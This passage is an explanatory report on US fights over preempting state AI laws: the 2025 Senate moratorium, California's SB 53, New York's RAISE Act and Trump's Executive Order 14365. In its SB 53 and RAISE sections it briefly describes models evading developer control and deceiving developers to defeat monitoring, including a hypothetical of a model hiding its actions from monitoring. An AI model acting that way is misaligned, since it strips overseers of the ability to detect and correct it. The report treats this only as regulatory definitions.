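Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, used broadband funding to tie the moratorium more closely to the budget. Congress created the $42.45 billion Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program in the 2021 infrastructure law to bring high-speed internet to places without it. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, divides the money among the states, which pass it on to companies that build the networks. By June 2025 NTIA had committed the money to the states, but they had spent very little of it.

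On June 5, Cruz's committee released text that added $500 million to BEAD, allowed states to spend BEAD money on AI infrastructure, and made compliance with the moratorium a condition of funding. The condition served a procedural purpose, because Congress often attaches conditions to grants, and a condition on spending is much easier to defend as a budget provision than a free-standing ban. This was the first attempt to use BEAD as leverage over state AI laws, and the Commerce Department made another in 2026.

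The first draft went further than Cruz's committee said. One subsection made the moratorium a condition of funding, but the next simply barred any "eligible entity" from enforcing an AI law for ten years. In the BEAD statute, an eligible entity is a state or territory, whether or not it takes new money. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, therefore argued that the text was still an outright ban.

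Cruz revised the moratorium, and by June 23 the parliamentarian had cleared a new version that called it a "temporary pause". Axios linked the new name to the Byrd rule. Cruz published the revised text on June 25. A day later the parliamentarian advised him to rewrite it because it might still break the rule, according to a Bloomberg report cited by the Center for American Progress. On June 27 the parliamentarian ruled that a narrower version could stay. Cruz's strategy therefore worked on this point, although Bobby Kogan, a budget expert at the Center for American Progress, had predicted that even a version tied to BEAD would probably fail.

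The two leaders of the Commerce Committee still disagreed about how much money was at stake. Cruz said the pause was voluntary and a state could avoid it by declining its share of the new $500 million. Cantwell said it threatened the entire $42.45 billion. Broadband Breakfast, in *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn’t Target BEAD Funding* (2025), called this "a $40 billion disagreement".

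The text mostly supported Cantwell. Bullock and Arnold (2025) analyzed the clauses in *The AI Moratorium*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI. One clause made only newly available money depend on compliance, as Cruz said. But another let the Commerce Department take back "grant funds" from a state that broke the conditions, without limiting this to the new money. A state that accepted any part of the $500 million and later enforced an AI law, even by mistake, could therefore lose its whole BEAD grant. A state that refused the new money would be safer. But if the department withdrew its old grant for another reason, such as poor performance, the state would have to accept the pause to get the money back.

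Cantwell used the example of Utah, which had a BEAD allocation of $317 million and a law requiring businesses to tell consumers when they are dealing with generative AI. If NTIA had divided the new $500 million in the same proportions as the original funding, Utah would have received about $3.7 million. Accepting that sum would have put the $317 million at risk. Cantwell went further than Bullock and Arnold and argued that Utah would have to comply even if it refused the new money, because it had not yet passed its allocation on to network builders.

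Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department would have made these decisions, undermined Cruz's assurances. He wrote on social media that the bill would create "a single national standard for AI" and end "the chaos of 50 different state laws", which it could not have done if states were free to ignore the program.

In *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (2025), Arnold and Bullock argued that companies could probably enforce the pause. Courts had let airlines sue to stop states from enforcing laws that a similarly worded federal statute preempted, and an AI company could have raised the pause as a defense when a state took it to court. They saw this as a second problem under the Byrd rule, because a state's promise not to enforce its AI laws can be a condition of a grant, but a private company's right to hold the state to that promise has nothing to do with federal spending.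 The parliamentarian apparently did not rule on the point.

### Who wanted the ban and who opposed it

The largest technology companies supported the moratorium, which was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). Two White House technology advisers, David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, also backed it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told Cruz at a hearing in May that it was hard to imagine how the company would comply with "50 different sets of regulation". Supporters also said that a patchwork of state laws would help China catch up.

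Business groups put more emphasis on small companies. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce said that conflicting local rules hurt them most because they cannot afford to work through them all. The American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups, called state-by-state compliance on a "paper-thin budget" a complete barrier to entry. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support* includes both statements, along with others from manufacturers, retailers and the conservative Club for Growth. Many of these groups said the pause would give Congress time to write national rules, though the bill did not require it to.

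Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, also supported the moratorium, a spokesman told IAPP. It would have suspended the AI law he had signed with reservations a year earlier.

The opposition was broader and crossed party lines. Forty state attorneys general opposed the ban, as did the conservative Heritage Foundation and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American labor unions. More than 260 state lawmakers wrote to Congress opposing it, according to MeriTalk. Governors of both parties also objected. The most damaging letter for Republican senators came from 17 Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, a press secretary in President Trump's first term.

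State officials mainly objected to losing the power to protect their residents when Congress had done so little to protect them. Tennessee's Republican attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, said states were a check on "what may well be the most powerful corporations in human history". Songwriters feared losing protection against AI copies of their voices and work. Civil rights groups expected states to lose rules against algorithmic discrimination.

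Child-safety groups and bereaved parents opposed the moratorium. Megan Garcia of Florida, who had sued a chatbot company over her 14-year-old son's suicide, told lawmakers it would give AI companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity". Jim Steyer, the head of the children's group Common Sense Media, said the bill took protections away and offered "nothing in return at the federal level". Supporters could answer that ordinary law on negligence and defective products would still apply to AI, but that depended on how courts would read the moratorium's exceptions.

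### The five-year compromise

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was the opponent Cruz most needed to win over. Her state's country music industry had championed the ELVIS Act, which restricts AI tools that copy an artist's voice without consent. She had also sponsored the Kids Online Safety Act, which Congress had not passed. On June 27, her office told Axios that she would try to remove the moratorium from the bill (*Scoop*, 2025).

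By Sunday evening she and Cruz had agreed on an amendment, number 2602, that cut the pause from ten years to five and kept the link to the $500 million. It also listed kinds of state law that could continue, including laws on children's online safety, child sexual abuse material, deceptive business practices, and people's rights to their own name, voice and likeness.

However, the exception protected the listed laws only if they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. In *The AI Moratorium*, a commentary published that night, Arnold and Bullock (2025) concluded that the amendment probably failed to protect the laws Blackburn cared about. The ELVIS Act is aimed almost entirely at AI, so AI companies bear nearly all of its burden, which makes it hard to call the burden proportionate. The previous version had exempted general laws without any such test, but under the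 amendment a company could also challenge a state privacy or facial recognition law by arguing that it burdened AI too heavily.

The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* rejected this reading and predicted the opposite problem, that states would stretch the exception to cover almost anything. A court might have agreed, but to find out whether its child-safety law survived, a state would have had to defend it in court against companies that had good reason to test the wording.

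Opponents focused on that phrase. A coalition of more than 130 child-safety and consumer groups said it would force states to prove their laws were not too burdensome. Cantwell warned it could affect thousands of pending lawsuits against social media companies. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of more than 240 organizations, told senators it would count a vote for the amendment against them in its ratings.

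Blackburn abandoned the deal on Monday, June 30, about a day after it was made, and joined Cantwell in an amendment that read, in full, "Strike section 40012." On Tuesday she said there had been "problems with the language" of the compromise. She also filed an amendment, printed in the Congressional Record (2025), to replace the compromise with the Kids Online Safety Act, which would have required online platforms to take reasonable care to protect minors from harms such as sexual exploitation and eating disorders. The amendment never came to a vote, but it suggests what she wanted in exchange for limiting the states. On the Senate floor she said it was frustrating that Congress had failed to pass laws on privacy and deepfakes when the states had passed them.

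Cruz gave a different account. He said that Trump had called the deal "a terrific agreement" and that it could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had not backed out. He blamed outside interests, including China, California's Democratic governor Gavin Newsom and a teachers' union leader. Brown and O'Brien (2025) pointed out in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, written for the Associated Press, that he did not mention the Republican governors, attorneys general and state legislators who had also opposed it. The evidence fits Blackburn's explanation better. The wording had the defect she complained of, and lawyers and advocacy groups had spent the previous day explaining it. Pressure from those groups probably mattered as well, since the text did not change between Sunday and Monday.

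### Why the vote was so lopsided

Cruz withdrew the compromise, so senators voted on the ten-year pause with the BEAD condition. The vote came after 4 a.m. on Tuesday, July 1, during a 27-hour session on amendments. Cruz voted to strike his own proposal. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it.

Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat who co-sponsored the amendment, said the result sent "a clear message" that Congress would not sell out children to enrich technology billionaires. Steyer, who was delighted by the result, said the moratorium had looked as if it might survive only hours earlier. The 99 votes therefore overstate how many senators opposed the idea, since they had not all changed their minds about state AI laws overnight.

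The Markup (2025) offers a better explanation, that a few Republican rebels were enough to defeat the moratorium. All 47 Democrats and allied independents opposed it, so with every senator voting, four Republicans could give them a majority of 51 to 49. When Blackburn left the deal, Cruz lost the senator most likely to bring other doubters with her. His remaining supporters could no longer save the provision, and voting for it would only have put them on record against their own governors and the parents of dead children. That motive is an inference, but Cruz's own vote is hard to explain otherwise.

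Republican leaders also had a much larger bill to pass. Tillis and Rand Paul of Kentucky had already said they would vote against the whole package, and leaders were still negotiating with Lisa Murkowski of Alaska. They could lose only one more senator, according to The Washington Times (2025). The House would also have to vote again, and Greene and the House Freedom Caucus, a group of hard-line conservatives, opposed the moratorium. Removing the moratorium took away one reason for Republicans to vote no. The Senate passed the bill 51 to 50 on July 1, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie, and the House agreed 218 to 214 on July 3, as Inside Privacy reports. Trump signed it the next day.

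The Senate rejected this particular ban, but several of the ban's leading opponents were open to federal AI law. Cantwell said after the vote that it would let Congress work on "a new federal framework". Blackburn's substitute amendment would have imposed federal rules on technology companies. Later that month, the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a foreign policy think tank, judged that the revolt within the majority party might deter Congress from trying again soon. It expected that any new attempt would need either another reconciliation bill or a compromise with Democrats, and thought the compromise particularly unlikely.

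## New state safety laws and the executive order against them, September to December 2025

After the Senate rejected the moratorium, states remained free to pass AI laws. By the end of 2025, the governors of California and New York had signed safety laws for frontier models, the most capable AI models. Biden's executive order had required developers of these models to report to the federal government, but Trump had revoked it. Supporters of preemption tried again in Congress in the autumn and failed. Trump then signed an executive order directing federal agencies to act against state AI laws.

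### California's SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It was the first frontier AI safety law in the country, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). A year earlier, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill by the same author, state senator Scott Wiener. Newsom then convened a working group of experts, and Wiener based the new bill on its recommendations. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described SB 53 as "much narrower" than its predecessor and "very light-touch". Newsom called it a blueprint for other states "in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework", as quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

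The law uses Biden's threshold. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning, according to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Any company that has trained such a model, or has started to, is a "frontier developer". Most duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

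A large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework has to cover how the company decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, what it does about them, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it handles the risk that a model used inside the company will get around human oversight. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

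California lets each company write its own safety framework instead of deciding how safe a model has to be. The state can penalize a company for breaking the commitments in its framework but not for making modest ones, and it cannot stop the release of a model it considers dangerous. The law is therefore easy to obey for companies that already publish such frameworks. By most accounts, Bullock notes, all frontier developers do. But until 2026 a company could have dropped its framework without consequences. Now it has to publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

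When a frontier developer of any size releases a new model, it must publish a report on the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments in the report and describe the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. These summaries give the state some information about unreleased models.

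Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such incidents include a catastrophe, a theft of model weights that leads to injury, and a loss of control over a model that injures or kills someone. The term also covers a model deceiving its developer to defeat monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behavior. The reports are exempt from public records requests, so the public will see only an annual summary without company names, starting in 2027.

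The law also protects employees who work on these risks from retaliation if they report a danger to the authorities, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. Penalties go up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, and only from large developers, although smaller ones have some of the same duties.

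California's legislators made some concessions to critics of a patchwork of differing rules. Developers can meet the act's incident-reporting rules by following a federal standard that the state has recognized as at least equivalent. The act also bars cities and counties from adopting their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. AI companies were divided on the law. Anthropic supported it early but would have preferred a consistent federal approach, according to Shen and Lim's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*.

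### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, only after legislators agreed to amend it. In her signing memo, she objected that it would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

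Hochul signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. They replaced the original text, mostly with California's wording. The table draws on Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), which compares the three versions.

| | SB 53 | RAISE, signed December 2025 | RAISE, amended March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs, or distilled from such a model | More than 10^26 operations |
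| Companies with the main duties | Revenue above $500 million | More than $5 million spent on computing for one frontier model and $100 million in total | Revenue above $500 million |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly independent audit | No | Yes | No |
| Ban on releasing a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No | Yes | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
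| Whistleblower protections specific to frontier AI | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | 90 days after becoming law | January 1, 2027 |

(Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually larger one.)

The ban on release was the only provision in any of the three versions that could have kept a model off the market because it was dangerous. The audit would have been the only outside check on whether companies followed their own safety plans. Hochul and the legislature gave up both, so the amended act, like SB 53, relies mainly on disclosure.

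New York's law, according to the text published by the State Senate, requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs before it can build, release or run a frontier model in the state. California has no such requirement. The statement must name the company's main owners, which for a privately held company means anyone who owns at least 5 percent. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services runs the system and can write further rules, including new reporting requirements. Cooley points out that California's regulator has no comparable power, so the two laws could diverge.

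For now the differences between the two states' laws are small. Suppose a company's engineers establish on June 1, 2027, that a model they use internally has been hiding its actions from the company's monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The company would have until June 4 to tell New York and until June 16 to tell California. Both states define the event the same way, so the company could satisfy both by filing within three days. A company that already follows SB 53 needs to do little extra work to comply with New York's law, though the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) correctly calls it "another unique state standard".

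New York was still setting up its AI oversight system in late 2026. The new office made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*) and opened its registration portal on November 10 (Chip Dispatch, 2026, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*). A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

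The approach has some support on the right. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), written for the conservative American Enterprise Institute, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

### Cruz's SANDBOX Act

Senator Cruz's first bill after the failed moratorium, the SANDBOX Act (S. 2750), dealt with federal rules. He introduced it on September 10, 2025. In a regulatory sandbox, companies can try out products under relaxed rules for a limited time. The Action Plan had recommended the idea in July.

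Under the proposed SANDBOX Act, a company that builds or uses AI could ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy for a waiver or modification of a federal regulation that stood in its way. The office would coordinate the decision with the agencies responsible for the rule. The company could then test its product or offer it temporarily, according to Hendrix and Lennett (2025), in *US Senator Ted Cruz Proposes SANDBOX Act to Waive Federal Regulations*. A waiver would last two years at first and up to ten in total, and some deadlines in the application process would be as short as 90 days. The program would end after 12 years, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2750*.

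Cruz said the sandbox was "not a free pass" and that AI companies would "still have to follow the same laws as everyone else", as quoted in Insurance Journal's *US Senator Cruz Proposes AI ‘Sandbox’ to Ease Regulations on Tech Companies* (2025). This is only partly true, because a company with a waiver would have to obey every other law but not the waived regulation, which its competitors might still have to follow. Supporters, including the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, praised the bill's flexibility.

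The SANDBOX Act would not have displaced any state law. Cruz presented it as the first step in a broader legislative framework, according to Akin's *Chair Cruz Introduces “Sandbox” Bill/AI Framework* (2025). The Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs, and had taken no further action on it by May 2026.

### The defense bill

Congress again considered preemption in November, this time as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets military policy. Lawmakers often try to attach unrelated measures to this bill because Congress passes it every year. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, led the effort to add a provision preempting some state AI laws. Sacks and Scalise wanted to head off regulation in New York and California in particular, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt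 State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025).

The Byrd rule does not apply to a defense bill, so supporters no longer had to present preemption as a budget measure. But without reconciliation they could again need 60 votes in the Senate, including some from Democrats, and Republicans disagreed about the provision. Republican critics included Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene and Governors Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas and Ron DeSantis of Florida, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri called it "a terrible provision".

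On December 2, Scalise told reporters that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption, though he was still looking for another, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). Five days later, negotiators released the final text without preemption, and the Senate passed the bill on December 17.

Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* suggested that this defeat might be an even bigger blow than the one in July. That is plausible, even though the July vote looked far worse. Supporters could blame the July loss on a rushed budget session and a compromise that collapsed overnight. In the autumn they had the support of the president and the House majority leader, and still could not get the provision into a bill that was certain to pass.

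A draft executive order against state AI laws had leaked in November, while negotiators were still working on the defense bill. Republican leaders reportedly urged Trump to hold the order back, but he no longer had a reason to wait once the provision had failed.

### The reasons given in Executive Order 14365

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The order could not cancel any state law, so he used it to assign federal officials tasks that might each lead to a lawsuit, a rule, a bill or the loss of a grant.

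In section 1 of the order, Trump argued that "50 different regulatory regimes" make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups. He also argued that some states force companies to build ideological bias into their models, and that some state laws reach beyond the state's borders and interfere with interstate commerce. He wanted Congress to pass a "minimally burdensome national standard", and said his administration had to act against the most "onerous and excessive" state laws until it did.

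The complaint about start-ups is a stronger objection to Colorado's AI Act than to the frontier laws. The Colorado act requires even a small developer of hiring or tenant-screening software to prepare documentation, while most of the duties in SB 53 apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

Trump named only Colorado as an example, to support the complaint about bias. He wrote that the state's ban on algorithmic discrimination "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid a different impact on protected groups. The concern is strongest when a lender's model correctly predicts that applicants from one group will default more often than those from another. If the lender adjusts the scores to approve both groups at the same rate, the predictions become less accurate.

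But Colorado's act covered only "unlawful" differences in treatment or impact, so it did not require equal approval rates, and a lender would have to adjust its scores only if discrimination law already required it. ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) adds that laws like Colorado's mostly require companies to test their systems and document the results, not to produce particular answers. The law firm also questions whether a model has any "truthful outputs" for a state to alter. Models make mistakes, and developers adjust nearly all of the leading ones after the initial training to make their answers meet the company's own standards.

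In 2026, the Justice Department and AI companies went to court over whether state AI laws unconstitutionally burden interstate commerce. Section 2 of the order is a single sentence making it federal policy to "sustain and enhance" American AI dominance through a minimally burdensome national framework. The later sections use that sentence as the test for state laws, which gives officials a lot of room to decide which laws conflict with it.

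### The litigation unit and the list of "onerous" laws

In section 3 of the order, Trump gave the attorney general 30 days, until January 10, 2026, to set up an AI Litigation Task Force. Its "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the policy in section 2. It could argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, is preempted by existing federal regulations, or is otherwise unlawful. The task force can challenge a law because it conflicts with Trump's policy, but the government still needs one of these legal arguments to win.

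Section 4 gave the Commerce Department 90 days, until March 11, 2026, to publish an evaluation of state AI laws. The department had to identify "onerous" laws that conflict with the policy and those the task force should consider challenging. At a minimum, it had to list laws that require models to "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that might violate the First Amendment by compelling developers or deployers to disclose information. It could also name state laws that promote innovation.

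The order does not define "onerous." ZwillGen expected the list to include Colorado's act and New York City's law on bias audits for hiring software. It also thought SB 53 and other laws in California and Utah that require disclosures about AI were likely targets.

### The conditions on federal money

Section 5(a) gave the Commerce Department the same 90 days to issue a notice making states whose AI laws were listed as "onerous" ineligible for BEAD "non-deployment funds". This is broadband money that states had planned to spend on things other than building networks. The department had withdrawn its approval for those plans in June 2025. Bullock cites an estimate that the funds will exceed $21 billion.

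This threat was harder to avoid than the one in the summer's budget bill, which states could have escaped by refusing a share of the new $500 million. Under the order, a state could lose money from its existing allocation without having accepted anything new. But Congress had not approved this condition, whereas it would have approved the earlier one by passing the bill. Trump qualified the threat with the phrase "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", which left open how much the department could withhold.

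Section 5(b) covered other grants. Trump told every agency to review its discretionary grant programs and determine whether it could refuse money to states with AI laws that conflict with his policy, but he set no deadline. A state that already had such a law could still qualify if it signed a binding agreement not to enforce the law while it received the grant. The effect would be similar to the failed moratorium, but imposed state by state and grant by grant. According to Bullock, the federal government gives state and local governments about a trillion dollars in grants each year, and more than a quarter of that is discretionary. He expects that agencies won't be able to withhold most of the discretionary money, because Congress created the programs for other purposes.

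Bullock considers section 5 the part of the order most likely to change what states do, since the prospect of losing money, or of waiting years for it, might discourage a legislature. But he quotes the conservative analysts Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry, who had pointed out during the fight over the moratorium that small conservative states with large rural populations need the broadband money, while California and New York can afford to do without it. The funding threat might therefore work best on Republican states and least on the two states that had just passed frontier laws.

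### The tasks for the two commissions

In section 6 of the order, Trump told the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission to open a proceeding on a possible national standard for what companies must report and disclose about their AI models. The standard would override conflicting state laws. SB 53 and RAISE are the obvious candidates for preemption. The chairman had 90 days to act after the Commerce Department published its list, so the deadline would be June 9, 2026, at the latest if the department published on time.

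In section 7 of the order, Trump gave the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission until March 11 to issue a policy statement on how the ban on unfair and deceptive practices applies to AI. The statement had to explain when that ban preempts state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs. The theory is conflict preemption. If a state forces a company to make its model give false answers, and giving customers false answers is deceptive under federal law, the company cannot obey both laws.

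Trump let the Federal Communications Commission decide whether to adopt a standard, but he told the Federal Trade Commission's chairman to explain the circumstances in which preemption occurs, which assumes that it does. The preemption theory also reversed the FTC's earlier position. ZwillGen notes that until 2025 the FTC's guidance had warned companies that biased algorithms might themselves be unfair or deceptive. How the agencies carried out these tasks, and whether they had the legal authority to do so, became clear only in 2026.

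### The legislative proposal and the child-safety exception

In Section 8, which also has no deadline, Trump told Sacks and Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, to prepare a recommendation for a federal law that would preempt state AI laws conflicting with the order's policy. He barred them from proposing to preempt otherwise lawful state laws on three subjects: child safety, AI computing and data center infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), and state governments' purchase and use of AI. He also exempted "other topics as shall be determined".

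The child-safety exception applies only to this proposal. Nothing in the order stops the task force from suing over a child-safety law, the Commerce Department from calling one onerous, or an agency from withholding a grant because of one. ZwillGen overstated the protection when it told clients that the order exempts child safety from "federal preemption efforts". Some right-leaning commentators argued that agencies would leave such laws alone anyway. The agencies had political reasons to do so, because concern about child safety had done much to hurt the moratorium in July.

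Bullock replies that the category is too vague for this promise to be reliable. States could rewrite many of the laws the White House dislikes as child-safety laws. Some laws also have more than one purpose. California's SB 243, on companion chatbots, contains protections for minors, but ZwillGen listed it among the likely targets because of its disclosure rules.

Under the standard language in Section 9, officials must carry out the order "consistent with applicable law", and the order gives nobody a right to sue the government.

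### What changed from the leaked draft

The order signed on December 11 assigned nearly the same tasks as the November draft and differed mostly in the reasons it gave. It left out the draft's attack on SB 53, which the draft had named alongside Colorado's act, and its dismissal of the "purely speculative suspicion" that AI might "pose significant catastrophic risk". It also no longer blamed such laws on "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy", meaning people who stir up fear of AI to get rules that serve their own interests.

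Bullock called the change a minor win for people worried about catastrophic risk. He estimated that it lowered the chance that the administration would target SB 53 from "virtually certain" to "merely probable". The original wording would also have contradicted the White House's Action Plan, which called for testing the most advanced models for national security risks. The order no longer named SB 53 as an example, but the Commerce Department could still list the law and the task force could still challenge it.

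The draft had not mentioned child safety. The White House added it in two places, as a goal for federal legislation in section 1 and as the exception in section 8. It also required agencies to consult Sacks when they reviewed their grants, which Bullock thought might make them slightly more willing to withhold money.

### First reactions

Technology trade groups welcomed the order. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice said that start-ups would struggle with a "50-state patchwork of red tape" and that the federal government was the right regulator for interstate commerce (Route Fifty, *Trump signs order targeting ‘cumbersome’ state AI regulation*, 2025). The Information Technology Industry Council offered to help with the legislative proposal.

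Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, agreed that letting 50 states write core technical rules would be "self-sabotage", but wanted the states to keep their traditional powers over consumer protection, fraud, privacy and crime. None of those subjects is on Trump's list of exceptions.

Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, said that if Trump really wanted to deal with contradictory state laws, he could work with both parties in Congress on a federal standard. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the large technology companies, said the order showed that the White House listened only to those companies' chief executives. She predicted the order would put Trump at odds with most Americans and with "his AI-skeptic MAGA base".

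Republican opposition to the defense bill provision gave that prediction some support. DeSantis, a critic of the provision, had also objected before Trump signed the executive order that such an order cannot preempt state legislation. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump signed his order. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) concluded that New York and California were setting the de facto safety rules for frontier AI companies while Congress struggled to agree on federal ones.

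## Federal agencies try to carry out the order, 2026

In Executive Order 14365, Trump sought lawsuits from the Justice Department and gave tasks to three other agencies. A year later, there was no public sign that any of those three had displaced a state AI law or taken broadband money from a state because of one. The Commerce Department had apparently never published its list of "onerous" laws, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had no deadline to meet until Commerce did so. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had proposed a policy statement but had not adopted it.

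### The list that did not appear

The Commerce Department's evaluation of state AI laws was due by March 11, 2026. It was supposed to come first because the broadband condition and the FCC's deadline both depended on it.

In April, more than a month after the deadline, Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* reported that the Commerce Department had neither completed nor announced the evaluation. The department did not respond to the reporters, and a White House official said only that there would be more progress in the weeks and months ahead. Some wiki pages nevertheless say that the department published the evaluation on time.

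The list does not seem to have come out since. On November 29, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) described the year's main attempts to override state AI laws as an executive order, a White House framework for legislation and a proposed agency statement, but did not mention a list. That omission does not prove the list was never published, but a federal list of condemned state laws would have been hard to miss, since every state on it would have had a reason to complain.

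Nobody in the administration has publicly explained the delay. Axios pointed out that the agencies had little time to devise new policies that would stand up in court. The administration may also have wanted to avoid a fight with a Republican state, since Utah's disclosure rules were among the likely candidates for the list. Until the list is published, states cannot challenge their inclusion, and legislators have to guess which bills the administration would object to. But Commerce also cannot use the list to declare a state ineligible for money until then.

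### Where the $21 billion stands

The "non-deployment funds" at stake are about half of the money in the BEAD broadband program. When the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs BEAD, first invited applications in 2022, it gave examples of uses other than building networks, such as workforce training, telehealth, digital literacy and cybersecurity. In 2025 it withdrew its approval for such plans and promised new guidance.

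Trump's order added a second question to that guidance, whether a state's AI laws made the state ineligible. On March 6, 2026, five days before the deadline, NTIA's head, Arielle Roth, postponed guidance on both questions. She said the agency needed time to review comments and hear from state broadband officials again, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026).

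Officials missed more target dates for the guidance. In April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators that he hoped to finish it "over the next two months". In June, Roth told a House subcommittee it would come "this summer". On September 3, NTIA announced that some of the money would pay for another round of network construction for homes and businesses that earlier rounds had missed. It did not say how much, and it left other uses to "subsequent guidance" (quoted in Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants*, 2026). The next day, the agency said this further guidance was not coming right away, according to Neenan's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026).

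By the end of September, Jeanne Shaheen, a New Hampshire Democrat, and Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, had led a letter urging Lutnick and Roth to release the guidance. Four other senators signed it, including Bill Cassidy, a Louisiana Republican (Keith, 2026, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*).

The threat has not worked as Trump designed it. The order was meant to treat states with "onerous" AI laws differently from the rest, but so far all states are waiting for NTIA's guidance. A legislature that drops an AI bill to protect its broadband money gets nothing until NTIA says what the money is for. The threat may still deter some legislators, who know that the guidance could contain an AI condition.

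The delay has also raised the question of whether the states will get the money at all. Roth has described the $21 billion as savings from the administration's decision to favor the cheapest technology over fiber-optic cable. Four House Democrats objected in a letter published by the Office of Rep. McClain Delaney (2026). They argued that the BEAD statute expressly lets states use their allocations for purposes other than construction, and that NTIA broke the law by not approving each state's plans for both kinds of spending together. They also quoted Lutnick's February testimony that returning the money to the Treasury "is not the plan".

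The letter relies heavily on a clause that requires NTIA to reallocate any money a state has not used by the deadline to other states with approved plans. This is a good argument against sending the $21 billion back to the Treasury, but it is less help to an individual state with an AI law. If NTIA refused to approve that state's spending until the deadline passed, its share might go to states without such laws under the same clause.

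### California takes the money and keeps its laws

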